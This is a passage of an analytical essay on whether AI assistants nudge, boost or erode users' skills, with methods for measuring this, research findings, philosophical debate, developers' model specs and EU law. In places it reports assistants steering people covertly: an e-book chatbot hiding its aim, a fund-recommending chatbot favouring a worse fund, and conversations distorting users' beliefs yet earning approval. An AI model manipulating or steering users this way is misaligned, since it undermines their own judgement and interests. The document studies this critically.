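| Two weeks later, after no practice | 61% |

The two measures follow by subtraction:

- TRC = 84 − 62 = 22 points
- ETE against active practice = 61 − 68 = −7 points
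- ETE against no practice = 61 − 61 = 0 points

The 22-point gain is useful to anyone who has the assistant open when they read an advert. But two weeks later, people who had practised with it were no better than people who hadn't practised, so it did not work as a long-term boost. We can't tell from the scores whether it was a nudge or a short-term boost, because a bare verdict of "misleading" and a clear explanation could both produce them.

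Whether the 7 points count as erosion depends on what people would have done without the assistant. People who would have checked the claims themselves miss the improvement that comes from practice and now perform worse than if they had never used the assistant, while those who wouldn't have checked lose nothing. If 40% of users would have checked, and they respond like the average volunteer, the assistant lowers its users' performance by an average of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points.

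Other results would call for other readings. The table assumes that the assistant helps while people have it.

| Later score compared with no practice | Later score compared with active practice | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Lower | A nudge or short-term boost, with erosion for people who would have practised |
| Higher | Lower | A long-term boost, but a weaker one than practice, with erosion for people who would have practised |
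| Higher | Level or higher | A long-term boost at least as good as practice |
| Lower | Lower | Erosion, whichever of the two people would have done |

Trattner calls a tool "verification on loan" if it helps people now but later leaves them level with a comparison group. Whether the label applies depends on which group is chosen. In Trattner's hypothetical case, people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after active practice and 60% after neither. The help is on loan compared with active practice, but people who used the tool still score 10 percentage points higher than those who did neither.

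To find out whether people got worse in absolute terms, the company would also have to test them before practice, on problems it knew to be equally hard.

### How such a test can go wrong

Calling two groups "level" in these readings requires separate evidence, because a small trial can find no significant difference even when the true difference is large. Trattner therefore asks researchers to decide in advance which differences would be too small to matter, and to call two groups equivalent only if the whole confidence interval falls inside that range. If the company chose 5 points, a 90% confidence interval from −3 to +3 would support "level", but one from −9 to +9 would be inconclusive. Similarly, if the interval for the gap of −7 ran from −11 to −3, the company could say that the assistant taught less than practice did, but not that the shortfall was more than 5 points.

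Trattner's own team ran into several of these difficulties in a study. They assigned 552 American adults to practise judging health claims in one of three ways. One group saw the AI's verdict first, another saw the evidence and had to judge the claim before seeing the verdict, and the third had sources but no AI. About eight days later, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims.

Soon after practice, people in the verdict-first group got 88.6% of claims right with the AI and 69.2% without it. In the evidence-first group, the figures were 92.1% and 64.3%. Trattner does not treat these gaps as estimates of Tool-Removal Cost, because everyone had the AI for the first four claims and lost it for the last four. By then, people may have been more tired or may have learned from the earlier claims. Randomizing which claims came with help would have solved this problem.

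The delayed test was inconclusive as well. Judging the evidence first gave people no detectable advantage. They did slightly worse than those who had only read the verdict, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also couldn't establish that the groups were equivalent within 5 points. Because every group practiced, they couldn't tell whether anyone had learned anything from it.

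The test straight after practice is a further complication because it gives people more practice. A company can deal with this by randomly choosing who takes that test and measuring the later effect among those who didn't.

### Testing for steering

Neither measure would show whether an assistant steers people when there is no right answer, as with the two job offers. In such cases, a designer can check whether people choose differently when the presentation changes but the facts don't. If they do, the presentation has, by definition, nudged them.

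The designer could give everyone the same facts about the start-up and the insurer, and decide at random which job comes first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 57% choose the start-up when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. Putting it first would then lead 14 more people in every 100 to choose it. The designer could also vary the framing at random, telling some people that the start-up has an 80% chance of surviving and others that it has a 20% chance of closing. Some replies could also mention the option of staying in the current job. Three features with two versions each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible replies, and testing all of them would show whether the effects add up or whether one depends on another.

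The designer should compare opposite versions of the assistant with each other, because comparing the assistant with no assistant could hide the steering. Pushes in opposite directions cancel out, as they would have in Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment.

A deployed assistant writes its own replies, so the designer also needs to know how often it produces each version. They could ask it the same question several hundred times and count how often each option comes first. If the start-up comes first in 90% of replies, then 0.9 × 57 + 0.1 × 43 = 55.6% of people would choose it, compared with 50% if the order were random. In this example, naming the start-up first so often would lead between five and six more people in every 100 to choose it, even if no one at the company had intended that.

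A designer can also test whether people's choices respond to facts, as they should. If the insurer raised its offer by £8,000, many people ought to reconsider. If users react strongly to the order of the jobs but hardly at all to the extra money, the assistant is probably not helping them reason about the decision.

### Whose goals the choices serve

Designers can also ask people what matters most to them before they talk to the assistant, and later check whether their choices fit. A boost should help people act on their own goals, so people who want different things should keep choosing differently, whereas a nudge toward one option moves everyone toward it. This check is inferred from the definitions and is not an established test, but it is easy to try.

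Suppose 100 people each have the same two job offers, one from a start-up that pays more and one from an insurer that is more secure. Half of them care most about pay and half about security.

| | No assistant | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care most about pay and choose the start-up | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Care most about security and choose the insurer | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
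| All choices that fit the person's goal | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| All choices of the start-up | 50% | 50% | 80% |

Assistant A helped 20 more people choose in line with their goals, but a designer who counted only how many people chose the start-up would conclude that it had no effect. Assistant B led 30 more people to choose the start-up, but the number who chose in line with their goals stayed the same, because it led as many people away from what they wanted as toward it.

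Movement toward one option isn't always a bad sign. In the fund experiment, everyone who invested 100 units was better off with the same fund, so good advice would have led them all to choose it. People's goals can also change for good reasons during a conversation, for instance when someone realises how much they would hate the commute. Most importantly, Assistant A may not have taught anyone anything, since a nudge tailored to each person's goals would produce the same figures. Only a later test without the assistant could distinguish such a nudge from a long-term boost.

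Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, separate goals from skills in a similar way. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless the person needs it to avoid one of these. Someone who has GPS, for example, is no more disempowered after losing the ability to navigate by the stars. An assistant could also disempower someone whose skills remain intact.

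### Experiments in a live product

A company can run some of these tests on its ordinary users. The usual method is a randomised holdout, in which the company withholds a feature from a random share of users for a while and compares them with everyone else. This would estimate erosion directly, because people in the holdout would do whatever they normally do without the assistant, and the company would not have to guess what proportion of them would practise.

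The difficulty is that people who like an assistant don't want to lose it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in a study of whether AI makes software developers faster. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which they could do with AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and other people declined to join the study.

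The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI would have saved the most time. METR estimated that AI saved 18% of the time for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and 4% for new recruits. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation further. The study measured speed, not skill, but a holdout designed to detect erosion of skill would also lose people who didn't want to work without the assistant, and those who rely on it most would be the most likely to leave.

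METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. For many questions about nudging and boosting, a company could avoid the problem by giving everyone an assistant and varying only how it replies. For example, half of the users who ask about a relative risk could get the absolute figures, and the other half could get the same figures and an offer to learn the rule. Comparing the two groups would show whether the lesson works, but not whether people would have been better off with no assistant.

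When a company can't randomise at all, it can compare people who started using an assistant at different times. Trattner cites a working paper that made this comparison using 30 months of records from 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. But students choose when to start, and someone who turns to AI because they are struggling might have done worse in the exam anyway.

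Companies could also ask users short questions to answer without help. Before answering a question about a new drug, the assistant might occasionally ask, "What would you want to know first?" A user who had the lesson a month ago and now asks for the starting risk probably remembers the lesson. The question has to concern a new case, and the user must be able to skip it. Because the question will also remind people of the rule, the company should compare users who had the lesson with users who didn't but are asked the same question.

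### Signals in usage logs

Logs already contain some weaker evidence, such as repeat questions. If someone asks in March what a "30% lower risk" means and asks the same thing about other drugs in April and May, that person probably isn't retaining the explanations. If their later questions already include the starting risk, they may have learned to look for it. But the log looks the same whether someone stops asking because they learned the rule, lost interest or moved to a rival assistant.

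The form of the questions may be informative too. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In some, people asked "what should I say" or "what do I respond" at every step of a romance, sent what the assistant wrote with little or no change, and came back for the next message. The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A designer could treat repeated requests for messages to send as a reason to look more closely, though they don't prove that the person couldn't have written the messages alone.

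Designers could also measure how long people think before asking for help, since more thinking time went with greater improvement in Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles. The measure is harder to interpret outside a laboratory, where a pause may mean that the person was thinking or doing something else.

How well people do with the assistant is a poor substitute for any of these. Wu and colleagues used people's scores from the middle phase of their experiment to predict how they would score at the end, working alone. The predictions were about 6% higher than the actual scores for people who had asked for help, and slightly too low for those who had not.

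### How people talk to the assistant

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* reports that people who did better with an assistant tended to do worse without it. The researchers had 111 people play the end of a game of Othello with help from a chatbot based on GPT-5.5, and then two similar endgames alone. Another 100 people played all three without help. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

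People who had the chatbot in the first game finished it with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for people playing alone. In the later games, without the chatbot, the two groups differed by only a quarter of a disc. On these figures, the chatbot looks like a nudge or a short-term boost, with no sign that it eroded players' skill.

But among the 97 people who finished every game, assisted and unaided scores were negatively correlated, at −0.31. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the order of the players reversed completely, and 0 that the scores were unrelated.) Of the 29 people who did well with the chatbot, 11 also did well alone, compared with 45 of the 68 who did badly with it.

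The researchers then looked at what people typed. Some mostly asked for the next move, while others explained their thinking, for example that a move looked good because it would gain the most discs.

| What people typed more often | Correlation with assisted score | Correlation with unaided score |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for the next move | +0.38 | −0.22 |
| Their own reasoning | −0.05 | +0.36 |

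The chatbot's setup partly explains the negative correlation. The researchers gave the chatbot the best available move each time, so anyone who asked for the move could score well without understanding the game. Asking for the move would help less if the assistant made mistakes, and the correlation might then shrink or disappear. But many real assistants are now very good at the tasks people bring to them, so the pattern may extend beyond board games.

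People who explained their reasoning in at least 40% of their messages finished the later games with 1.8 more discs than people who had never had the chatbot. Explaining one's reasoning to an assistant may turn it into a boost. One player said that the opponent couldn't take a certain corner, and the chatbot pointed out a diagonal the player had overlooked. The chatbot could hardly have corrected that mistake if the player had only asked where to move next.

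The researchers did not tell anyone how to talk to the chatbot, though, so people who like to think about games may both explain more and play better. They tested this possibility using each player's first unaided move, confidence in that move and self-rated skill. None of these accounted for the result, but they were crude measures that barely predicted how well people played. An earlier Connect Four experiment with 139 people found a similar link between explaining and unaided play.

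A designer counting such messages in a log would also have to decide what qualifies. "I'm considering G2. Does this work?" looks like reasoning, but the chatbot gave direct answers to messages of that kind much more often than to other messages that showed reasoning. It rarely gave direct answers to questions about why something had happened on the board. Counting how often people express a thought could therefore mix those who are working the problem out with those who are asking for the answer more politely. If the company also rewarded users for thinking aloud, they might well type more without putting any more thought into the problem.

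### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

Companies routinely ask users to rate replies, but these ratings can be a poor guide to whether people are choosing well or learning. In the Othello experiment, one player lost the assisted game by 19 discs to 45 and complained that the chatbot was "not helpful" because it kept telling them to think about the opponent's options. They then averaged 36 discs alone, which tied for the best result in the experiment. Another player typed "where?" and then "now?" four times, narrowly won, and strongly agreed that the chatbot had matched what they wanted, but averaged 24 discs alone. Both are extreme cases that the researchers picked out.

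Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in a much larger sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when people had acted on the assistant's words in ways that didn't reflect their values, and they often expressed regret in those conversations. So people marked the assistant down for harm they had noticed, but not for false beliefs they still held.

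This comparison is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, people chose whether to give one, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, it gives developers a reason for caution, because many train assistants partly on what users prefer. Companies can use ratings to judge whether people are likely to come back, which matters for boosting too, since people can't learn from an assistant they have stopped using. Trattner suggests measuring satisfaction, but separately from what people can do later.

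### Dropouts, privacy and withheld help

All the later tests depend on people coming back. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, many more people dropped out when they had to use the assistant, and a delay of weeks gives people more time to drop out. Suppose that in the health-claims example only 86% of each group returned, about the same share as in Trattner's study. If everyone who left the assistant group would have got every claim wrong, the group's true score would be 0.86 × 61 = 52%. If they would have got every claim right, it would be 52 + 14 = 66%. For the active-practice group, the range is 58% to 72%. These ranges overlap, so we can't be confident in the 7-point gap without assuming something about the people who left.

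Such extremes are unlikely, and a company can narrow the range by comparing how people who left and people who returned performed at the start. But it should still count everyone it assigned, and report how the result changes under plausible assumptions about those who are missing. In a live product, people may also leave because the assistant has helped them. Someone who has learned to read risk figures has less need to ask about them, so a company that tests only its remaining users could miss the people the assistant has helped most.

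To follow people for months, a company has to keep records of what they asked, which may include questions about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Sharma and colleagues protected privacy by using software that summarises groups of similar conversations, so that no one had to read the originals without permission. But they saw each conversation in isolation and usually couldn't tell what the person did next, which a test for boosting needs to show. Following a smaller group of volunteers over time would be a reasonable compromise, although volunteers may be keener to learn than other users.

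Some experiments would also require a company to make its product worse for someone. Randomising which job an assistant mentions first seems fairly harmless, since one of them has to come first. But telling people only the relative risk while they decide about real cancer treatment, to see how many it sways, could harm them. Trattner advises against withholding an assistant during real, high-stakes decisions that people would ordinarily be entitled to use it for, and against delaying a necessary correction to avoid affecting a later test. In such cases, researchers can use simulated or past decisions. For example, a woman who has already decided about her own mammogram could judge an invented test for another disease, where a mistake would not affect her care.

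## When should an assistant nudge, boost or simply answer?

Designers can test how an assistant affects people's choices and skills, but these tests can't determine what it ought to do. Some writers want assistants to steer people gently toward what is good for them. Others want assistants to help people judge for themselves, and many users only want an answer. The right policy for a given request depends mostly on whether the assistant can know what the person wants, how soon they must decide, and whether they will face the same problem again.

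### The case for choice engines

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) argues for assistants that steer. He starts with consumers who lack information or have biases, and who therefore impose costs on their future selves, which he calls internalities. For example, someone who buys a cheap fridge that wastes electricity pays higher bills for years. A "choice engine", an AI system that helps people choose, could work out the running costs and put a more efficient fridge at the top of the list, while the cheap one would still be on sale.

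An AI system can also fit its advice to the person. A single pension default has to serve both a 25-year-old with debts and a 60-year-old who owns a house, while an assistant could suggest a different rate to each. Sunstein treats the differences between people as a reason for personalisation and for a high degree of freedom of choice.

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) extends the idea to externalities, the harm that people's choices do to others. Choice engines might nudge consumers to take account of this harm, or even require them to, and the law might authorise or require such engines. The assistant would then no longer work only for the person consulting it. If it ranks fridges by carbon emissions, which benefits everyone, instead of by running cost, which benefits the buyer, the buyer should at least know that.

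This builds on Sunstein's argument in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) that "choice architecture and nudges are inevitable". An assistant comparing two job offers has to mention one first, so it may as well choose the order that helps the user.

The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus disputes this in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). He points out that many ways of presenting the same options lead to roughly the same choices, and that researchers have had to work hard to find the ones that don't. Some known effects also weaken with experience. For instance, people who trade often become less inclined to overvalue things just because they own them. Koralus compares choice architecture to town planning. Every town has some layout, but many old towns grew without a planner, and the fact that streets must run somewhere doesn't justify any particular plan.

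Both of them have a point. An assistant has to put something first, but it could pick the order at random or by a criterion the user has chosen. Sunstein's argument implies that developers are responsible for how their assistants present options, but not that they may pick whichever presentation produces the result they prefer.

### The case for judging for oneself

The argument for boosting depends partly on who runs the assistant. Herzog and Hertwig cite the criticism that nudging relies on benevolent choice architects, and Sunstein himself warns that self-interested companies might use choice engines to exploit the weaknesses these engines are supposed to correct. Boosting gives people some protection because they can use the competence they gain where the architect has no control.

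One of the boosts Herzog and Hertwig list is lateral reading, a habit of professional fact-checkers. To decide whether to trust a web page, they search for what other people say about its source instead of studying the page closely. Someone whose assistant praises a certain broker could likewise look up the broker elsewhere, though asking the same assistant would do little good.

Koralus thinks even a well-meaning assistant could do harm. In his view, people who refuse AI's help may be overwhelmed by the number and difficulty of modern decisions, but if they accept it, the system's priorities may gradually replace their own, which he calls "autocomplete for life". *Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute's reply to *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026), raises a similar worry. Liberals such as Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice partly on the ground that people know their own situation best.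 On the reply's reading of Sunstein, AI weakens this argument because it can identify a person's biases, and even predict what she will want next year, better than she can. *Brave New Nudge* considers a choice engine's effectiveness its greatest danger.

Koralus sees this as a danger because people need to be able to adapt, which he illustrates with the history of pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension based on their final salary. It required hardly any decisions, so accepting it without much thought was sensible. Then the system changed, and the same habit became costly. Today's defaults often put people into index funds. That may suit them now, but it doesn't prepare them to notice if it stops doing so. Any recommendation rests on a model of how the world works, and if most people act on the same model, fewer will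 try alternatives that everyone could learn from.

This drawback is real, but Koralus doesn't show how large it is. An employee who wasn't automatically enrolled in a pension might have learned no more about investing, and would have less money.

He adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. Someone comparing two jobs may realise only halfway through that they hate commuting. An assistant that predicts their preferences from past choices could recommend a job before they find this out.

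Koralus wants assistants to behave more like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions on a subject but doesn't try to win them over to a view. The aim is "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning), in which a person would keep their judgement whichever of the relevant questions they went on to consider.

In his example, a hungry person in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. They would order the same thing if they stopped to think about nutrition and delivery times. But if the delivery app shows a large banner with the most popular dishes in the area, they order one of those instead because they're afraid of missing out. The banner may be accurate, and it removes no options, but it has led the person to replace a choice they would have stood by with one they probably wouldn't.

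The standard is less demanding than it sounds, because it doesn't require people to think about everything. Someone who has stocked their fridge with care can take out whatever is there for dinner and still choose well by their own judgment. For the same reason, Koralus accepts that defaults don't in themselves undermine autonomy. His disagreement with Sunstein is therefore narrower than it first appears, since a recommendation would pass Koralus's test if the person would still accept it after considering what matters to them.

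Who should decide which questions matter is much harder to say. Koralus concedes that asking questions guarantees nothing, because manipulators can use them too. A manipulator might ask, for example, "What will your children think of you if you stay?" Even an honest tutor's opinion influences which issues the student has to face. Koralus suggests that communities could develop shared sets of questions, and that users could choose among these and keep control of their own assistants, but this is only an outline. In the BIT experiment, an assistant that asked open questions did little to reduce bias, which suggests that the questions would at least have to be specific to the problem.

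### The case for just answering

Many people who ask an assistant a question just want the answer, and this is often rational. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that people can have good reason to believe an expert without having the expert's evidence, because nobody has the time or training to check more than a small part of what they believe. A patient who overrules the pharmacist after reading three articles about a drug is thinking more independently, but probably isn't reasoning any better.

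Sunstein supports this view too. In a paper abstract carried by the Living Library, he notes that many people prefer not to make choices about their health or retirement, and might pay a good deal to delegate them to an institution they trust. He uses the term "choice-requiring paternalism" for an institution overriding that preference by insisting that they choose. An assistant would be doing a mild form of this if someone asked which of two dishwashers was quieter and it asked what quietness meant to them.

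Deferring to an adviser is reasonable only if you have some reason to think the adviser is reliable and on your side. A doctor has a licence and professional duties, and patients can complain to a regulator. With an assistant, people may know only that its earlier answers sounded right, and participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted most of the wrong answers too. So a plain answer should make clear how likely it is to be right, what it is based on, and when to ask somebody else. For the dishwashers, the manufacturers' two noise ratings would be enough.

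### Conditions for choosing

Supporters of boosting don't recommend it for everything. Herzog and Hertwig count among its limits that people must be able and willing to learn a skill. In a 2017 article setting out rules for policymakers, Hertwig concluded that nudging is probably more efficient when people can't or don't want to learn. He thought boosting safer when policymakers are unsure of people's goals, when those goals differ or conflict, or when the choice architects may not be benevolent. A nudge steers people toward a goal the architect chose, which may be the wrong one, while a boost lets them choose their own.

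An assistant also has to consider how often the person will use what they learn. As a rough guide, a lesson is worth the effort if

*n* × *p* × *b* > *c*

where *n* is the number of later occasions for using it, *p* is the chance that the person remembers and uses it each time, *b* is the benefit on each occasion, and *c* is the effort of learning. Suppose a ten-minute lesson would save someone five minutes each time, and the chance that they remember it is one half. If the problem comes up every month, they save 12 × 0.5 × 5 = 30 minutes in a year, three times what the lesson cost. If it comes up only once more, they save two and a half minutes on average and have wasted the rest. Time is only one of the possible benefits, and some people like learning for its own sake, but the calculation shows why the same lesson can suit one request and not another.

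Four requests show how these conditions work together.

| Request | Is the goal clear? | Can the person learn now? | Will it come up again? | Sensible reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've got crushing chest pain. Can it wait until morning?" | Yes | No | Seldom | An instruction |
| "Should I pay more into my pension?" | Mostly | If they are interested | Every few years | A recommendation with reasons |
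| "Why am I always broke before payday?" | Mostly | Yes | Every month | A method, with practice |
| "Should I leave my partner?" | No | To some extent | Seldom | Help with thinking it through |

When someone describes chest pain, the assistant should first tell them to call the emergency number now. This is a plain answer and also a strong nudge, because it is firm and leaves out the alternatives. Neither of the usual objections to nudging applies, since almost everyone with this symptom wants to survive and no company gains by sending them to hospital. Even if only one in ten people who describe such pain were having a heart attack, getting that person treated in time would justify the nine unnecessary calls. This is no time for a lesson on base rates like the one in the sepsis problem, but the assistant could offer to explain the warning signs another day.

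Suppose someone earns £30,000 and pays 5% of it into a pension, and their employer will match contributions up to 8%. Contributing 8% would cost them another £900 a year before tax, and the employer would add another £900. The assistant can recommend 8%, give that reason, and mention what would change the advice, such as not being able to pay the rent. Someone who only wants the figure can stop reading after the recommendation. A course on investment would be wasted on most people, but they might remember to ask about matching when they change jobs.

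Choosing a fund needs more caution, because the company that runs the assistant may also sell funds. Disclosing this may not be enough, since investors in the index-fund experiment who knew the bank had an interest followed its chatbot just as readily. The assistant would be more useful if it worked out the total charges on every available fund, including those from other companies.

Budgeting is the best case for a boost, because the person can practise every month and will soon see whether the method works. On payday, they subtract the bills due before the next payday and divide what is left by the number of weeks until then. Someone with £1,900 in pay and £1,300 in bills would have £150 a week for four weeks. The assistant could do the sum in the first month, let the person do it in the second, and only check it in the third. It could also suggest a self-nudge, such as a standing order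 that moves the bill money to another account on payday.

But if the bills come to £1,900, nothing is left to divide. The person may need to claim a benefit or renegotiate a debt, and the assistant should tell them so directly instead of teaching them to be thrifty.

**The partner.** Someone asking whether to leave a partner has uncertain and probably conflicting goals, and the assistant has heard only one side. The person will describe the relationship differently after a quarrel than after a good weekend, and a recommendation would reflect whichever account the assistant got. The assistant would do better to ask how long the problem has lasted, whether the partner knows about it, and what would have to change for the person to want to stay. The aim, as in Koralus's account, is a decision the person would still stand by after considering such things. The questions are meant to help with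 this one decision, since few people face it often enough to become good at it.

If the person still asks what the assistant thinks, it could give a tentative view, since adults can weigh an opinion without obeying it, and say that it has heard only one side of the story. If the person is afraid of their partner, though, their safety comes first, and they need to know whom to contact. If they have already decided and want to know how to end a joint tenancy, the assistant should explain how.

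### What boosting costs

Boosts take effort, and people differ in how much time and energy they can spare. Suppose 60% of graduates and 20% of everyone else accept the budgeting lesson, which saves each person who takes it £30 a month. The average saving is £18 for graduates and £6 for the others. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown by £12 a month. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that boosts can create or worsen inequality in this way. Something similar may have happened in the Sierra Leone trial, where students who were already good at maths gained the most.

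Boosts can reduce inequality. Herzog and Hertwig cite a short school training programme that taught pupils to picture a goal and its obstacles, then plan how to deal with them. It can improve children's self-control and reading, and it reduced the gap in later enrolment between children from richer and poorer families. A lesson in class also reaches children who would never have volunteered, which an assistant's optional lesson can't do.

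Nudges can also miss the people who need them. Koralus cites research showing that warning labels on sugary drinks had only a small effect on people with poor self-control, whom they were meant to help. The labels had a larger effect on people without that problem, who disliked the labels.

The other drawback of boosting is what Herzog and Hertwig call the trap of individualising responsibility. A company might teach its users to ask whether a recommendation is sponsored and then blame those who forget, when it could have protected all of them by keeping paid recommendations out of its advice. If a developer can remove a hazard for everyone, doing so is much better than teaching people to avoid it.

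### What developers have promised

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

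In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says it wants the model to consider how a person might respond to information they lack, consequences they have overlooked, or a chance to think more carefully. The model can point out, for example, that someone may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

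This is close to Koralus's position, and it rules out the stronger kinds of choice engine. The model could warn a buyer that they will probably regret the cheap fridge, but it couldn't order the efficient one based on that prediction. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several reasons all support the same answer, so the examples don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of these, since waiting an hour to send it does almost no harm. It is less clear how far the model should go with someone about to leave a marriage.

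OpenAI had made similar commitments before. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* called for models that empower users "to make their own best decisions" and don't steer them with an agenda. In August 2025 the company said that when someone asks about a personal decision, such as whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons, rather than give an answer.

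OpenAI has also explained why it doesn't want its models to act on a view of what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models decided which instructions to obey on that basis. That is a good reason for restraint, although a company that writes the defaults for a popular assistant can't avoid such judgements completely.

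*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of these rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A shop that builds a sales assistant on OpenAI's models may therefore be able to switch off some of the support for customers' own judgement.

The Spec also covers personalised answers. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and that the model should fully and accurately answer questions about how it used what it knows about them. This partly answers one of Koralus's objections to personalised nudges, that people who each get a different nudge have no shared experience to object to. But it helps only users who think to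 ask, and only if the model can explain its own behaviour correctly.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, deals with reliance more directly and accepts the kinds that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to encourage use or dependence that isn't in the person's interest. This standard respects people who only want an answer. Its weakness is that people can misjudge how reliance affects them, as the students in Bastani and colleagues' study did, and may endorse reliance that harms them.

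OpenAI introduced a study mode in July 2025 that guides students with questions and hints instead of simply giving solutions, and Google and Anthropic offer comparable features. Students can turn OpenAI's study mode on and off, which meets the requirement that a boost be voluntary but also lets them avoid the guidance when they are short of time.

None of these documents guarantees how a model behaves. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about how models should behave, using each developer's own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In one case, GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees when it was supposed to be "rationally optimistic". Newer models may do better, and automated judges can make mistakes, so the figure is imprecise, but it is still a reason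 to check models' behaviour.

### What the incentives favour

A company that earns money from advertising or commissions has a reason to steer users, and the e-book experiment showed how well that can work. Outsiders also have an interest in steering them. Koralus notes that agencies that help firms rank higher in search results now also help them appear in ChatGPT's answers. An assistant could therefore favour a product in which its developer has no stake.

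Subscriptions create more mixed incentives. People renew if they find the assistant useful, and they notice the benefit of a quick, pleasant answer immediately. The benefit of a lesson comes later, and people may not connect it with the assistant. But a subscriber who has learned to budget and asks fewer questions costs less to serve, provided they don't cancel. Schools and some employers pay for skills, and they can insist on evidence of how well people perform without the assistant, which an individual user would find hard to get. Boosts are therefore more likely in products for education and training than in a general assistant.

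Koralus hopes for a market in which assistants that belong to their users compete to serve them well. This works only if people can tell good service from bad. Most of the e-book readers missed the chatbot's bias, and people might choose the assistant that agrees with them most.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. For the main ban to apply, several things must be true together:

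- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

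A separate provision bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where this distorts their behaviour and significant harm is likely. Both bans apply even if the company did not intend the harm.

An assistant that hid its commission while talking a confused pensioner into risking all their savings would likely violate both bans. Most of the steering in the experiments probably would not. The e-book chatbot that hid its aim was deceptive, but ending up with a different novel is hardly a significant harm. The worse index fund cost someone investing 100 units about 2% of their money. Over a lifetime of saving, such a loss might become significant, and a court would have to decide at what point it did.

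The Act doesn't ban nudges as such. An employer can have an assistant suggest a default contribution, and according to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Accidental steering is hard to fit into the main ban, because nobody has purposefully designed an assistant to give nervous people more discouraging advice. Someone who gradually loses a skill by relying on an assistant has usually not been deceived either.

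European consumer law covers part of what the ban leaves out. It forbids businesses to mislead customers or disguise advertising, even when each customer loses very little. A company that presented paid recommendations as impartial advice could break that law while causing far less harm than the AI Act's ban requires.
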